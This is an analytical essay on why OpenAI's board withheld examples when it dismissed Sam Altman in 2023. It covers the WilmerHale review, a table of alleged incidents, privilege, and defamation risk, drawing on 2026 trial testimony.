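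Platformer made a version of this criticism during the crisis, arguing that the board's silence had allowed Altman to become the hero of the story. Companies often part with chief executives without giving reasons, but usually both sides have agreed to the departure and want to protect their reputations. Altman had made no such agreement, so he and his supporters were free to talk, and the directors could expect them to.

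The experts Atkins consulted after the trial thought poor governance was a more likely cause of the episode than poor legal advice. If they are right, the lawyers' advice does not excuse the directors. A board can question cautious advice, ask what it may safely disclose, or decide to accept some legal risk.

### They had no adequate case

Many employees took the silence as a sign that the case against Altman was weak. They presumably reasoned that growing pressure gave the directors more and more reason to disclose any serious, provable deception they knew of, and that because the directors disclosed none, they probably knew of none. The employee letter did not go quite that far, but its signatories treated the lack of written evidence as a reason to reject the decision.

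Statements by OpenAI's leaders made it easier for employees to suppose that only a personal quarrel could explain Altman's removal. Lightcap had ruled out malfeasance, and Shear had ruled out a specific disagreement about safety. Nadella, who had asked for a specific reason and not received one, later guessed that the reason was jealousy.

The technology journalist Kara Swisher was among the best-known critics of the directors. Gary Marcus, a writer and former academic, describes her as believing that the board had staged a palace coup over a mere difference of opinion. *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, by Marcus, quotes her verdict: "A clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery". Marcus disagreed with Swisher, so his summary may not do her argument justice.

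Murati's conduct is perhaps the best evidence that the directors' case was weak. She had supplied some of the complaints. Early on the Monday she texted Altman that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons and the issues with you", according to Field. She was then the first to sign the employee letter. If the directors could not persuade someone who shared many of their criticisms and had heard all their reasons, they might not have persuaded anyone else at OpenAI.

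But Murati may have accepted the criticisms and still wanted Altman back. She testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Lopatto reported, and that was reason enough to sign. In her deposition, she also stood by her own complaints about him but described them as "completely management related". A view between the board's and Swisher's is therefore possible, in which Altman was a difficult manager but had done nothing that justified risking the company.

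How the directors reached their decision adds to the doubt. According to Lopatto, Toner acknowledged in her deposition that the board had neither given Altman and Brockman a chance to tell their side nor pulled either man's personnel file. Directors who have not heard the accused person's answers cannot be sure which of their examples that person could rebut, so they might prefer to publish none.

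Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, two members of the board that took over, rejected Toner's and McCauley's account in The Economist in 2024. They wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with the company. That contact began after the events in dispute, so it is weak evidence about what he had told their predecessors. They also relied on the WilmerHale review, which found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This conclusion is milder than Swisher's because it allows that the board was entitled to dismiss Altman, even though it was not obliged to.

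The new board has also said little. According to Lopatto's running report, Shivon Zilis, the former director, told the jury she was most concerned that the firm OpenAI had hired to investigate did not tell the public what had really happened. Zilis was a witness for Musk and his lawyers represented her, but her complaint has some force. The new board published only a summary of the investigation, so if the old directors' silence suggests they had a weak case, the new board's reticence raises a similar question.

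### The board had already given its reason

Soon after Altman's return, Marcus argued that people had overlooked the simplest explanation, which was that the directors meant what they wrote. He listed the theories then popular online, which were that D'Angelo had acted out of a conflict of interest, that the board was merely incompetent and, ridiculously in his view, that Toner was a communist. He complained that nobody who held these theories had considered that the directors might have had a legitimate concern about Altman's candour.

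Marcus thought the settlement supported his view. Altman gave up his board seat, let Brockman lose his, and accepted an investigation, while D'Angelo stayed on the board. Marcus doubted that Altman would have conceded so much if there had been no legitimate complaint against him. He had also noticed Altman's demand for a statement clearing him. None of this is conclusive, since people settle disputes for many reasons and Altman did get his job back. After Toner's interview in 2024, Marcus wrote that all the evidence since the dismissal had seemed to support his reading.

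This explanation gained more support when Sutskever's testimony became public. One reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter wrote that "it was the stated reason" and that there had been no hidden discovery or scandal behind the dismissal.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, suggesting to Nadella that the announcement was a definitive statement of why the board had acted. Schizer, Musk's expert witness on nonprofits, gave this view some support when he told the jury that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of a nonprofit board's work, The Mendocino Voice reported. He called it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. If he is right, a lack of candour is serious enough that the removal needs no worse offence to explain it.

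Schizer charged $1,500 an hour, and he answered hypothetical questions on the assumption that Molo could prove his facts. His opinion also concerns what justifies a dismissal, not how much a board should tell other people about one.

Some commentators had made Molo's point in November 2023. They argued that in the guarded language of company announcements, "not consistently candid" means that the chief executive lied to the board about something important. Others thought it might mean only that he was evasive or hard to work with. Lopatto, who was reporting on the trial when Molo questioned Nadella, disagreed with Molo in her notes. She remembered widespread speculation about what the phrase meant, including whether Altman had done something criminal.

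It is harder to find a prominent person who makes the further claim that the board owed outsiders no details. Marcus argued that the stated reason was true, and Molo argued that it was clear, but neither argument implies that it was enough for employees deciding whether to resign. The best support for this claim is OpenAI's structure, since the directors owed their duty to the mission and the bylaws did not require them to give reasons.

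### Which of these views fit together

Several of these views are compatible. Mowshowitz holds two of them, believing that the directors gave their real reason but explained it badly. Achiam criticises the silence and also thinks the dismissal was unjustified.

One can also accept that the directors were constrained and still blame them. By the Friday evening they may have been unable to identify their sources or ignore their lawyers. But they had chosen the date of the removal, and before choosing it they could have asked the executives for consent to speak. A defender would have to show that the directors could not have prepared better without alerting Altman.

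The belief that the board had no adequate case is harder to classify, because people mean different things by it. Anyone who thinks the directors invented a complaint out of jealousy must also think the announcement was false. But someone who thinks Altman misled the board over matters too minor to justify dismissal can accept all of it as true. That person could also believe the directors kept quiet partly to protect their sources and partly because they knew how minor the incidents would look in print.

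Someone can also believe that the board owed outsiders no particulars and still think, with Mowshowitz, that it should have given some.

### What the disagreement depends on

Five questions separate these views, and most of them are at least partly matters of fact.

- Did the directors have examples they could have published? McCauley confirmed under oath that six incidents had contributed to the decision, according to Heath. The dispute is about whether the directors could have documented them in November 2023, and whether outsiders would have found them serious.
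- What did the lawyers require? An instruction to say nothing would excuse the directors more than general advice to be careful. It would excuse them less if they never asked what they could safely disclose. It also matters whether a given lawyer was advising the directors or representing the company, as the one who pressed Toner to resign apparently was.
- Could the directors have protected their sources in another way? They might have obtained signed statements in advance or described incidents without names. They also had at least one example that did not depend on an employee, because McCauley testified that Altman had misrepresented her own opinion of Toner to others.
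- What do boards normally disclose when they dismiss a chief executive? If they seldom say more than OpenAI's did, the announcement was conventional and the reaction to it was unusual. If boards that dismiss someone against his will usually give particulars, the directors departed from ordinary practice when they most needed support.
- Would an explanation have changed the outcome? Toner told The TED AI Show that employees had heard that either Altman would return at once or the company would be destroyed, and that some were also about to make a lot of money from the tender offer. People with those worries might have signed the employee letter whatever the directors published. Mowshowitz thinks that the lack of a real explanation doomed the dismissal, though he allows that it might have failed anyway.

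## Whether the board had examples it could have published

Before they voted, the directors knew of at least six examples that former directors, reporters and lawyers made public between December 2023 and May 2026. But the examples may have relied too heavily on other people's evidence for the board to publish them, or they might have looked too minor in print to convince anyone.

### Toner's December interview

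Toner told The Wall Street Journal on 7 December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety, but declined to discuss specifics, Robison reported. Al-Sibai pointed out in *Ex-OpenAI Board Member Refuses to Say Why She Fired Sam Altman* that readers still did not know what Altman had supposedly been dishonest about.

Toner had left the board by then. The new board hired WilmerHale the next day, and the coming investigation may explain why she held back from December to March. Hetzner noted that when she gave examples on a podcast in May 2024, she described it as her first long interview since the investigation had closed. But the investigation cannot explain the silence during the five days in November, because it had not yet begun.

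One example became public without Toner disclosing it. The Journal reported that Altman had complained to other directors about her critical paper, and that this had reinforced their existing doubts about him. On 8 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that he had also misrepresented directors' views of her to one another. A central part of the board's case was therefore public three weeks after the dismissal, and one day after Toner had declined to discuss it.

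### The WilmerHale review

According to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, Altman's side first wanted the whole board to resign, but the departing directors held out for a few days and won an independent investigation, a seat for D'Angelo and a say in who joined the new board. Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation. OpenAI (2023) announced that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale.

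Over three months, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of their findings on 8 March 2024. They concluded that the announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". They found that the decision came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. They also found that the old board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without hearing from Altman. In their view, the board had the discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

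Lawyers who had read the internal documents thought that the board's announcement gave its real reasons, which makes it harder to argue that "not consistently candid" was a pretext. But this finding is about what the directors believed. OpenAI did not report whether the lawyers thought Altman had in fact misled anyone.

WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" does not establish that the board was wrong to dismiss him, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, took it to mean that the board should not have dismissed him. Others have inferred that the lawyers found no lies, since lying to a board would surely require removal. That inference depends on what WilmerHale meant by "mandate", which OpenAI did not explain.

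The summary describes no incidents. WilmerHale had examined the issues brought to the old board and others it had found itself, but OpenAI did not identify any of them. Heath, in *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI’s board after investigation into sudden firing*, called the summary "frustratingly light on details" and noted that the new board was using the same vague language as the old one. On a video call with reporters that day, Altman apologised for believing that a former director was harming OpenAI, but would not elaborate.

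The new board also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These would address two of the old board's complaints, about Altman's undisclosed interests and employees' fear of criticising him. OpenAI did not link the measures to those complaints, and a company might adopt both after any leadership crisis.

It is unclear whether a full written report exists. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) stated that the lawyers had submitted their report that day and that OpenAI had not published it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) also referred to a report. OpenAI wrote only that WilmerHale had "briefed the Special Committee several times" and that the committee had reviewed the findings. Both accounts could be true, since lawyers often give briefings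 as well as a document. But if WilmerHale gave its conclusions only in briefings, OpenAI may have no full text to release or to show a later director.

The new directors had fewer excuses for withholding examples than the old ones, who had needed to hide the coming vote from Altman and then worked through a weekend of resignations. The new directors may have wanted to protect the people WilmerHale had interviewed, and Musk had sued OpenAI the month before. They had also just expressed full confidence in Altman and had an interest in ending the argument, which a list of incidents would have restarted.

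McCauley had doubts about Taylor's impartiality. In her deposition, which Heath excerpted, she said Altman had proposed Taylor as a director before the dismissal. She recalled that Taylor had told D'Angelo in an interview that he had long known Altman and had many connections to him. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to question the independence of Taylor or Summers, but that he had been too removed from the investigation to judge it. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, sat on the board that declared its confidence in him.

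By March 2024 the new board had access to the old board's complaints and to everything WilmerHale had found. It published no examples either, so a board's silence is poor evidence that it has none.

### How the examples came out

Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies, leaked before the review ended. *An OA update*, a forum post written shortly before OpenAI released the summary, mentions "newly-leaked-but-old information" about Murati, Sutskever and the fund. Its author guessed that the leak came from people close to the old board, who had no control over what the investigators would publish.

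Toner gave four examples of her own on The TED AI Show on 28 May 2024, where she accused Altman of "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and in some cases "outright lying". She said the directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes and, after her paper came out, had lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. She said she could not share all her examples.

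OpenAI did not answer Hetzner's request for comment. Toner and McCauley had just argued in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and Taylor and Summers rejected their account of Altman in the same magazine.

The complaint about safety remained vague until 28 March 2025, when The Wall Street Journal published an extract from Keach Hagey's book. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* says that Hagey interviewed dozens of insiders. By Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then the company's newest model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman also had not told the directors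 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Mowshowitz thought that Hagey had definitively answered most of the important remaining questions.

The documents came out last, starting in early 2026, when the court in *Musk v. Altman* unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of Toner's and McCauley's depositions. In April, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote in The New Yorker about memos by Sutskever, Dario Amodei (who left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic) and others. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that they called the contents "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

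In May the jury watched video testimony from the two former directors. Toner repeated under oath that the board had learned of ChatGPT from social media, according to *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. McCauley described a "pattern of lying" that others in the company had begun to copy, producing "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit", Lopatto reported. Asked about testimony from four former colleagues that he had lied to or misled them, Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice.

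### The main incidents

The safety committee, called the Deployment Safety Board, was supposed to review models before their release. Three of the six incidents in the table are about what Altman said, or did not say, about the committee's work. Delays are counted from 17 November 2023.

| Incident | When the directors knew | Who supplied it | Would publishing it have exposed a source? | Altman's or OpenAI's answer | Public by |
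|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | October or November 2023 | Sutskever and McCauley, both directors | No employee | OpenAI: Altman remembered it very differently; he offered a public apology during the talks on his return | 8 December 2023 (three weeks) |
| Altman did not disclose that he owned the startup fund | Before the vote; exact date unclear | D'Angelo, who asked about it by email | No | He held it temporarily, for tax reasons, and received no money from it | Early March 2024 (under four months) |
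| The directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter | November 2022 | The directors themselves | No | OpenAI did not comment to Fortune; staff had reportedly seen the launch as a "low-key research preview" | 28 May 2024 (six months) |
| Altman said the safety committee had approved three GPT-4 enhancements, when it had approved one | He said it in winter 2022; Toner learned otherwise later | Toner; how she learned it is unclear | Perhaps not, if committee records showed it | A general denial that he had misled the directors | In outline 28 May 2024; in detail 28 March 2025 (16 months) |
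| Altman did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval | Before the vote; exact date unclear | Unclear | Possibly; it would also have accused Microsoft | The same general denial | 28 March 2025 (16 months) |
| Altman allegedly said the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from the committee's review | Autumn 2023 | Murati, whose screenshots Sutskever passed on | Yes | The same general denial | 28 March 2025 (16 months) |

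McCauley confirmed five of these under oath as reasons for the decision. The sixth was that Altman had stalled on adding an AI safety expert to the board. Toner said in her deposition that he had contributed to a deadlock by proposing people with "more of a commercial startup background". The fund was not among the six incidents that the lawyer put to McCauley. In summarising the trial evidence, however, Lopatto described Altman's lack of candour about it as the primary reason for his removal. Toner testified that there was no single cause. The four directors may have disagreed about which examples mattered most, which would have made a short public statement harder to draft.

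### What could have appeared on 17 November

The directors knew about three of the incidents first-hand and could have published them without exposing an employee. One was how they had heard about ChatGPT. Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT launched, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, Field reported in The Verge's courtroom updates, so the directors did not invent the complaint a year later to justify removing Altman. Zilis was a witness for Musk, but she and Toner agree on this point.

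According to Toner, some founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund was structured and whether it created conflicts of interest with OpenAI's own investors. He then emailed the board, including Altman, about it. At first the directors worried about fairness, because OpenAI was giving the fund's companies money and engineers' time without OpenAI's investors necessarily sharing in the benefit. The replies then revealed that Altman owned the fund, though he had been sitting on the board as someone with no financial interest in OpenAI. The board could have described this email exchange, which included Altman, without mentioning the dinner.

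The claim about McCauley's opinion of Toner also involved only directors. Altman had allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave, and McCauley denied saying so. Sutskever and McCauley were still on the same side on the Friday of the firing, but once Sutskever signed the employee letter on Monday, the board could no longer count on him to confirm what Altman had told him.

According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever testified that he had found Toner's paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that at least once he had supported removing her or asking her to leave. If the board had published this example, Altman could have replied that one of the four directors had agreed with him about Toner. That would have shifted the argument to Toner's conduct, though it would not have answered the charge that he misquoted McCauley.

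It is less clear whether the directors could have published the example of the GPT-4 enhancements. It was easy to understand, since Altman told the board that the committee had approved three enhancements when it had approved one, and someone could check both his statement and the committee's decisions. If Toner learned the true number from the committee's records, the directors could have published it safely, but if an employee told her, publishing it would have put that person at some risk.

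Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before the safety committee had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The directors had a different reason to hesitate over publishing this example, because on the day they most needed the support of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, they would have been accusing it of skipping a safety check.

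The GPT-4 Turbo complaint was the least suitable for publication. It depended on Murati's account of what Altman and a company lawyer had told her, and she was about to become interim chief executive. Murati later testified that Altman's statement to her was false. Sutskever, who had put the complaint in his memo, did not know whether the model had gone through the committee. Asked about it in 2025, he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

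Toner's deposition contains two more incidents that only directors and Altman would have needed to confirm. In April 2023, after proposing that D'Angelo leave the board, Altman agreed to talk to him about how he communicated with staff. Toner later found that Altman had either not spoken to him or had objected only that his product used Anthropic's models. Altman also wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's political campaign while still expecting him to rejoin the board, and dropped the idea when the three independent directors objected. The proposed donation would have been a vivid example of disregard for the board's independence, but not of a lack of candour, because Altman had told the directors about it in advance.

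### Whether the examples would have persuaded anyone

The release of ChatGPT was probably the example that would have spread most widely. Fortune put "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" in its headline when Toner first gave her list, and Daily Journal led with the same incident two years later. Readers need no background knowledge to see what is odd about a board learning of its company's best-known product from social media.

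OpenAI's employees had more reason to dismiss the example of the ChatGPT launch. Many of them had not expected the launch to matter much. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available to software developers since March 2022. Whether Altman should have told the board in advance depends partly on what it usually discussed. The omission looks deliberate if he regularly brought it smaller product decisions, but much less so if it met mainly to review finances. Toner testified that she was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", which for her made the omission worse. An employee could reply that the directors had lived with the problem for a year, and ask why it had become urgent in November 2023.

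The fund might have carried more weight with investors and the public, who know what an undisclosed interest is. Lopatto reported that Altman told the jury he had temporarily been the general partner, who controls a fund, because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and anyone else would have faced "adverse tax consequences". He also said he had never received money from it. His testimony explains why the fund was in his name and why he did not profit, but not why he hadn't told the board, which was the complaint. But in November 2023, employees would have heard within hours that he had made nothing from the fund, and many might have accepted that as a sufficient answer.

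The safety examples would have alarmed people more, possibly for the wrong reason. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's team preparing for artificial general intelligence, testified that the model in India did not itself present a huge risk. She was concerned about the precedent, because she wanted reliable safety processes in place before the technology became more powerful. Schizer, Musk's expert, likewise told the jury that "what matters is the process issue."

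That distinction also explains how Toner and WilmerHale could say the dismissal was not about safety even though four of McCauley's six incidents involve safety reviews or a safety expert. The directors were claiming that they could not rely on what Altman told them about safety checks, not that a product was dangerous. McCauley told the court that the board had no "high degree of confidence at all" in the information it received. Readers who saw "GPT-4" and "without approval" in a board statement might well have concluded that OpenAI had released something harmful, and customers could have reacted as if it had.

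Sutskever reportedly told employees that week about the misreported opinion without naming anyone, and they were unconvinced. The full version would have been a more serious charge, but readers would still have had to take McCauley's word over Altman's.

The reaction to the later disclosures suggests how persuasive a published list of examples would have been. Hetzner thought Toner's podcast remarks alone could be dismissed as "sour grapes". He gave them more weight because others had criticised Altman that same month, including Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had just resigned, and the actress Scarlett Johansson, who suspected OpenAI of imitating her voice. The directors had no such outside support in November 2023. But Toner was speaking six months after losing, when listeners could assume she was settling a score. A sitting board that published the same list on the day it acted would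 not have faced that suspicion.

Examples could also have been useful even if they hadn't won people over. Employees who signed the letter complained that they had seen no written evidence, and Nadella complained that he had no specific answer. Two or three dated incidents would have partly answered both complaints. According to Hagey, Murati and other executives told the directors at one meeting that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. If the directors had prepared a list, they could have read it out in that time, but half an hour is too short to write one and agree on what it can safely include.

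### The difficulty of publishing a pattern

If Toner was right that Altman could explain away any single incident, the board's case depended on the pattern of incidents. Sutskever similarly described his 52-page memo as an attempt to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence".

It is reasonable to draw a conclusion from several incidents together even if none is conclusive alone. Suppose a director thinks each of four incidents is as likely as not to have an innocent explanation. If the incidents are unrelated, the chance that all four are innocent is one in sixteen. But a newspaper reader who sees each incident followed by a rebuttal may reject all four as unproven without considering them together.

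Adding up the incidents also works only if they are independent, and some of the board's were not. Much of the memo came from Murati, so if she had misunderstood Altman, several items would have been wrong. A single explanation could also cover many incidents. Witnesses at the trial described Altman as averse to conflict, and Murati said that he told people what they wanted to hear. A sympathetic employee could accept all of that and see a bad habit where the directors saw dishonesty. The difference may not have mattered much to the directors, since the board would have been misinformed either way.

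Publishing the full memo would have identified sources and made unchecked claims public. One was that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever got this claim from Murati, who got it from Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. If Altman had disproved one such claim, he could have used the error to discredit the rest.

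Even after years of reporting, the case against Altman remained cumulative. Farrow and Marantz drew on more than 100 interviews, as well as memos, Slack messages and private notes, for their magazine investigation, but Tom's Guide's *'Almost a sociopathic lack of concern'* found no single "smoking gun" in it.

The board could still have made a cumulative case briefly. It could have written that it was acting on a pattern, given two or three incidents as examples, and added that it could not describe others without exposing employees. The unnamed person who spoke to Axios on the Tuesday said the board had acted on a pattern but gave no examples. When Musk's side put six incidents to McCauley in her deposition, the questions took about 120 words, fewer than the directors had spent on Murati in the announcement. The directors could not safely have used all six, but they could have vouched from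 their own experience for two of them, the ChatGPT launch and the misreporting of McCauley's opinion.

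## The legal advice and the risk of being sued

No director or lawyer appears to have said on the record that legal advice was the reason the directors held back even the examples they could vouch for. People often suppose it was, and they may be right.

### What is known of the advice

Toner told The TED AI Show that the directors' legal team knew in advance of the plan to remove Altman, which is the only direct statement about lawyers' involvement before the vote. She did not name the lawyers or describe what they recommended. The lawyers probably came from outside OpenAI, since the directors were hiding the plan from Altman and the company's own lawyers worked under him, but that is a guess.

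The advice to "keep mum" that the show's host mentioned was about the later investigation. Lawyers routinely tell witnesses not to discuss an investigation.

The rest is inference. Practising lawyers, writing in LegalTech News before WilmerHale had finished its review, described the announcement as "meticulously worded" to suggest that the directors had met their duty of care, the legal obligation to inform themselves before deciding. That wording sounds like a lawyer's. But they doubted that the directors had consulted anyone, and judged from the chaos that followed that any consultation was "cursory at best". Both impressions could be accurate if lawyers worked on the removal and the announcement but nobody prepared what the directors would say the next day.

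According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's account, the board stayed silent mainly to protect Murati, not because of legal advice. The talk of bad legal advice at the 2026 trial was about the dismissal itself.

By the early hours of Monday 20 November, Altman feared that the directors would sue him. In texts published by The Verge (2026), he told Murati he was still willing to walk away if that would help, but did not know what to do "if they are ramped up for crazy lawsuits against me". There is no sign that the directors planned to sue, and his text is not evidence of what their lawyers had told them.

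### The company lawyer's warning

Toner told The Wall Street Journal that an OpenAI lawyer had pressed her to resign during the staff revolt. According to Robison, the lawyer argued that Altman's dismissal might bring the company down and that Toner would breach her fiduciary duties unless she left immediately. Toner called this an "intimidation tactic". She answered that even OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

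She reasoned that the for-profit company was not "by definition" necessary to the nonprofit's mission, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. In the same interview, she said the dismissal was meant to strengthen OpenAI, and she was not saying she wanted the company to fail.

Other accounts place the reply in a different setting. Sutskever said it came at the board's meeting with the executives, and according to the employee letter, the directors also said it to the leadership team. The lawyer may have been at that meeting, or Toner may have made the point more than once.

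A company's lawyer represents the company, not its individual directors, and professional rules require the lawyer to make that clear when their interests conflict. Toner was therefore hearing from another party's lawyer, and she needed her own to tell her whether the warning was sound. It is also unclear from Toner's account, as reported, whether the lawyer represented OpenAI's nonprofit or its for-profit subsidiary. The difference matters because a lawyer for the subsidiary would naturally treat the subsidiary's survival as the main concern, while a lawyer for the nonprofit would have had to consider what the mission required.

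The warning overstated the law but had some legal basis. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) Delaware's Supreme Court held that people who control a charitable corporation must advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. The subsidiary was by far the nonprofit's most valuable asset. LegalTech News doubted that directors could consider only the interests of "all of humanity" and completely disregard those of investors and employees.

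In Toner's favor, the investors and employees had signed agreements accepting that the mission came first. Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, told the jury in 2026 that nonprofit directors owe duties of care, loyalty and fidelity to the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. None of these duties obviously requires a director to resign immediately because a decision has turned out badly. Courts mostly ask whether directors informed themselves and acted in good faith.

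The lawyer was pressing Toner to give up her seat, so the exchange is not evidence that anyone advised silence. It may still have made the directors more cautious. Toner's reply was one of the few specific things a director said that weekend, and within days more than 700 employees had signed a letter quoting it against her.

### Why the advice stays private

Attorney-client privilege protects what a client and a lawyer tell each other in confidence, but not the underlying facts. A court could make Toner testify about what Altman had told her, but not about how she had described it to her lawyer. The privilege also doesn't usually cover the lawyers' names or the dates they met with the directors, so the directors could probably disclose these without risking the privilege over the advice.

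Lawyers argued over this boundary at Sutskever's deposition. Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked which lawyers had copies of a second memo, in which Sutskever had criticised Brockman. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to reveal anything he had learned about that from his own lawyers. Molo objected that giving documents to a lawyer "doesn't make them privileged". He was generally right, since a memo written for the directors does not become privileged when a lawyer receives a copy, but what Sutskever's lawyers said to him about the memo could be.

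A client can lose attorney-client privilege by disclosing the advice. If a director had said publicly that the lawyers had told the board to say nothing, Altman's lawyers could have argued that she had waived the privilege and demanded to see the rest of the advice. The directors therefore had reason not to discuss the advice, whatever it was, so their failure to mention an instruction to keep quiet is only weak evidence that they never received one.

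Toner may not be free to disclose the legal advice even now. When a lawyer advises a corporation, the attorney-client privilege belongs to the corporation, and new management takes control of it, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985). If the lawyers were advising the four directors as OpenAI's board, OpenAI's present board decides whether to release the advice. If the directors had hired lawyers for themselves, they could release it.

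Altman and Brockman were also directors until the vote. Delaware courts generally treat every director as a client of the board's lawyers, unless the director has reason to know that the board is acting against him. So Altman might have had a claim to see advice that OpenAI's lawyers gave his colleagues in secret. That would have been a good reason for the independent directors to use separate lawyers and put little in writing.

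### Whether Altman could have sued for defamation

When people say the directors could not speak, they usually have the risk of defamation in mind. Two sample statements, one vague and one specific, help to show how large that risk was. The vague one is that Altman had shown a pattern of behaviour that raised doubts about his honesty, candour and willingness to accept oversight. It adapts the former directors' testimony, which Bloomberg Government quoted. The specific one is that Altman told Murati the legal department had cleared a new model to skip safety review, and that this was untrue. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Murati later said as much under oath.

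Under California law, which would probably have applied, Altman would first have had to identify a false statement of fact that damaged his reputation. The specific sentence is plainly factual. The vague one looks more like opinion, but that protected the directors less than a layman might expect. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies facts the speaker has not disclosed. Readers who learn that a company's directors doubt its chief executive's honesty will assume the directors know something. Courts give more protection to a speaker who states true facts and then gives an opinion of them, because readers can judge the opinion for themselves.

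A substantially true statement is not defamatory, and a public figure who sues has to prove that the statement was false. Whether the specific sentence was true depends on what Altman told Murati and what the legal department had actually said. Murati's screenshots were evidence about what Altman told her. To find out what the legal department had said, the directors needed to ask Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had cited, but Sutskever testified that he had never asked Kwon. A careful lawyer would also have kept the word "lied" out of the sentence, since Altman might have misunderstood Kwon.

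Proving the vague sentence true would have taken more work, because the directors would have had to show a whole pattern of behavior. Altman's lawyers could have questioned them about every item in the Sutskever memo, including the second-hand ones.

Altman would then have had to meet the higher standard for public figures, set by *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A court would almost certainly have treated him as a public figure, because he had testified before the US Senate that May and was the public face of ChatGPT. He would have needed clear and convincing evidence that the directors knew the sentence was false or had serious doubts about it. Sutskever testified that he "fully believed" what Murati told him. Failing to check a claim does not by itself meet the standard, though deliberately avoiding the truth can. Altman's lawyers would have pointed out that Sutskever had not contacted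 people the memo named as witnesses. The directors could have replied that asking around would have alerted Altman. This standard, which is hard for a plaintiff to meet, applies to both sentences.

The audience matters because California's Civil Code protects statements made without malice to people who share an interest in the subject. Malice here means ill will, or having no reasonable grounds for believing the statement. A California appeal court held in *King v. United Parcel Service* (2007) that the protection generally covers an employer who tells employees why it dismissed a colleague. Either sentence would probably have qualified if spoken at an all-hands meeting. A briefing for Microsoft might have qualified too, since Microsoft had an obvious interest in who ran OpenAI.

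A post on OpenAI's website would not have had this protection, because the general public is too wide an audience. The directors also could not count on a message to 770 employees staying private. The New York Times obtained their memo of Sunday 19 November almost at once, and courts sometimes hold people responsible when others repeat their statements, if they could have foreseen it. But if Altman had sued over a leaked message, he would still have had to meet the public-figure standard.

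A specific accusation made to the public would have carried the most legal risk, mainly because it would have relied on other people's accounts, while a vague one made only to staff would have carried the least. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the directors had already published a vague accusation on 17 November. If that statement was defamatory, they could already be sued for it. Adding a true incident that they had experienced themselves, such as learning of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, would have added very little risk and might have helped their defence.

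Altman would also have had practical reasons not to sue. California lets defendants ask a court to dismiss a weak claim over speech on a public issue early in the case, and a plaintiff who loses that motion usually has to pay the defendant's legal fees. If the claim survived, the directors' lawyers could have questioned Altman under oath about what he had told the board. He does not appear to have sued Toner after she accused him of "outright lying" in 2024. That is only modest evidence of what he would have done in November 2023, because by 2024 he had his job back and had little to gain from a lawsuit.

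The former directors' testimony in *Musk v. Altman* is a poor guide to what they could have said earlier, because California gives statements made in court proceedings almost absolute protection from defamation claims. McCauley could confirm six incidents in her deposition without worrying about how well she could prove each one.

### Other claims

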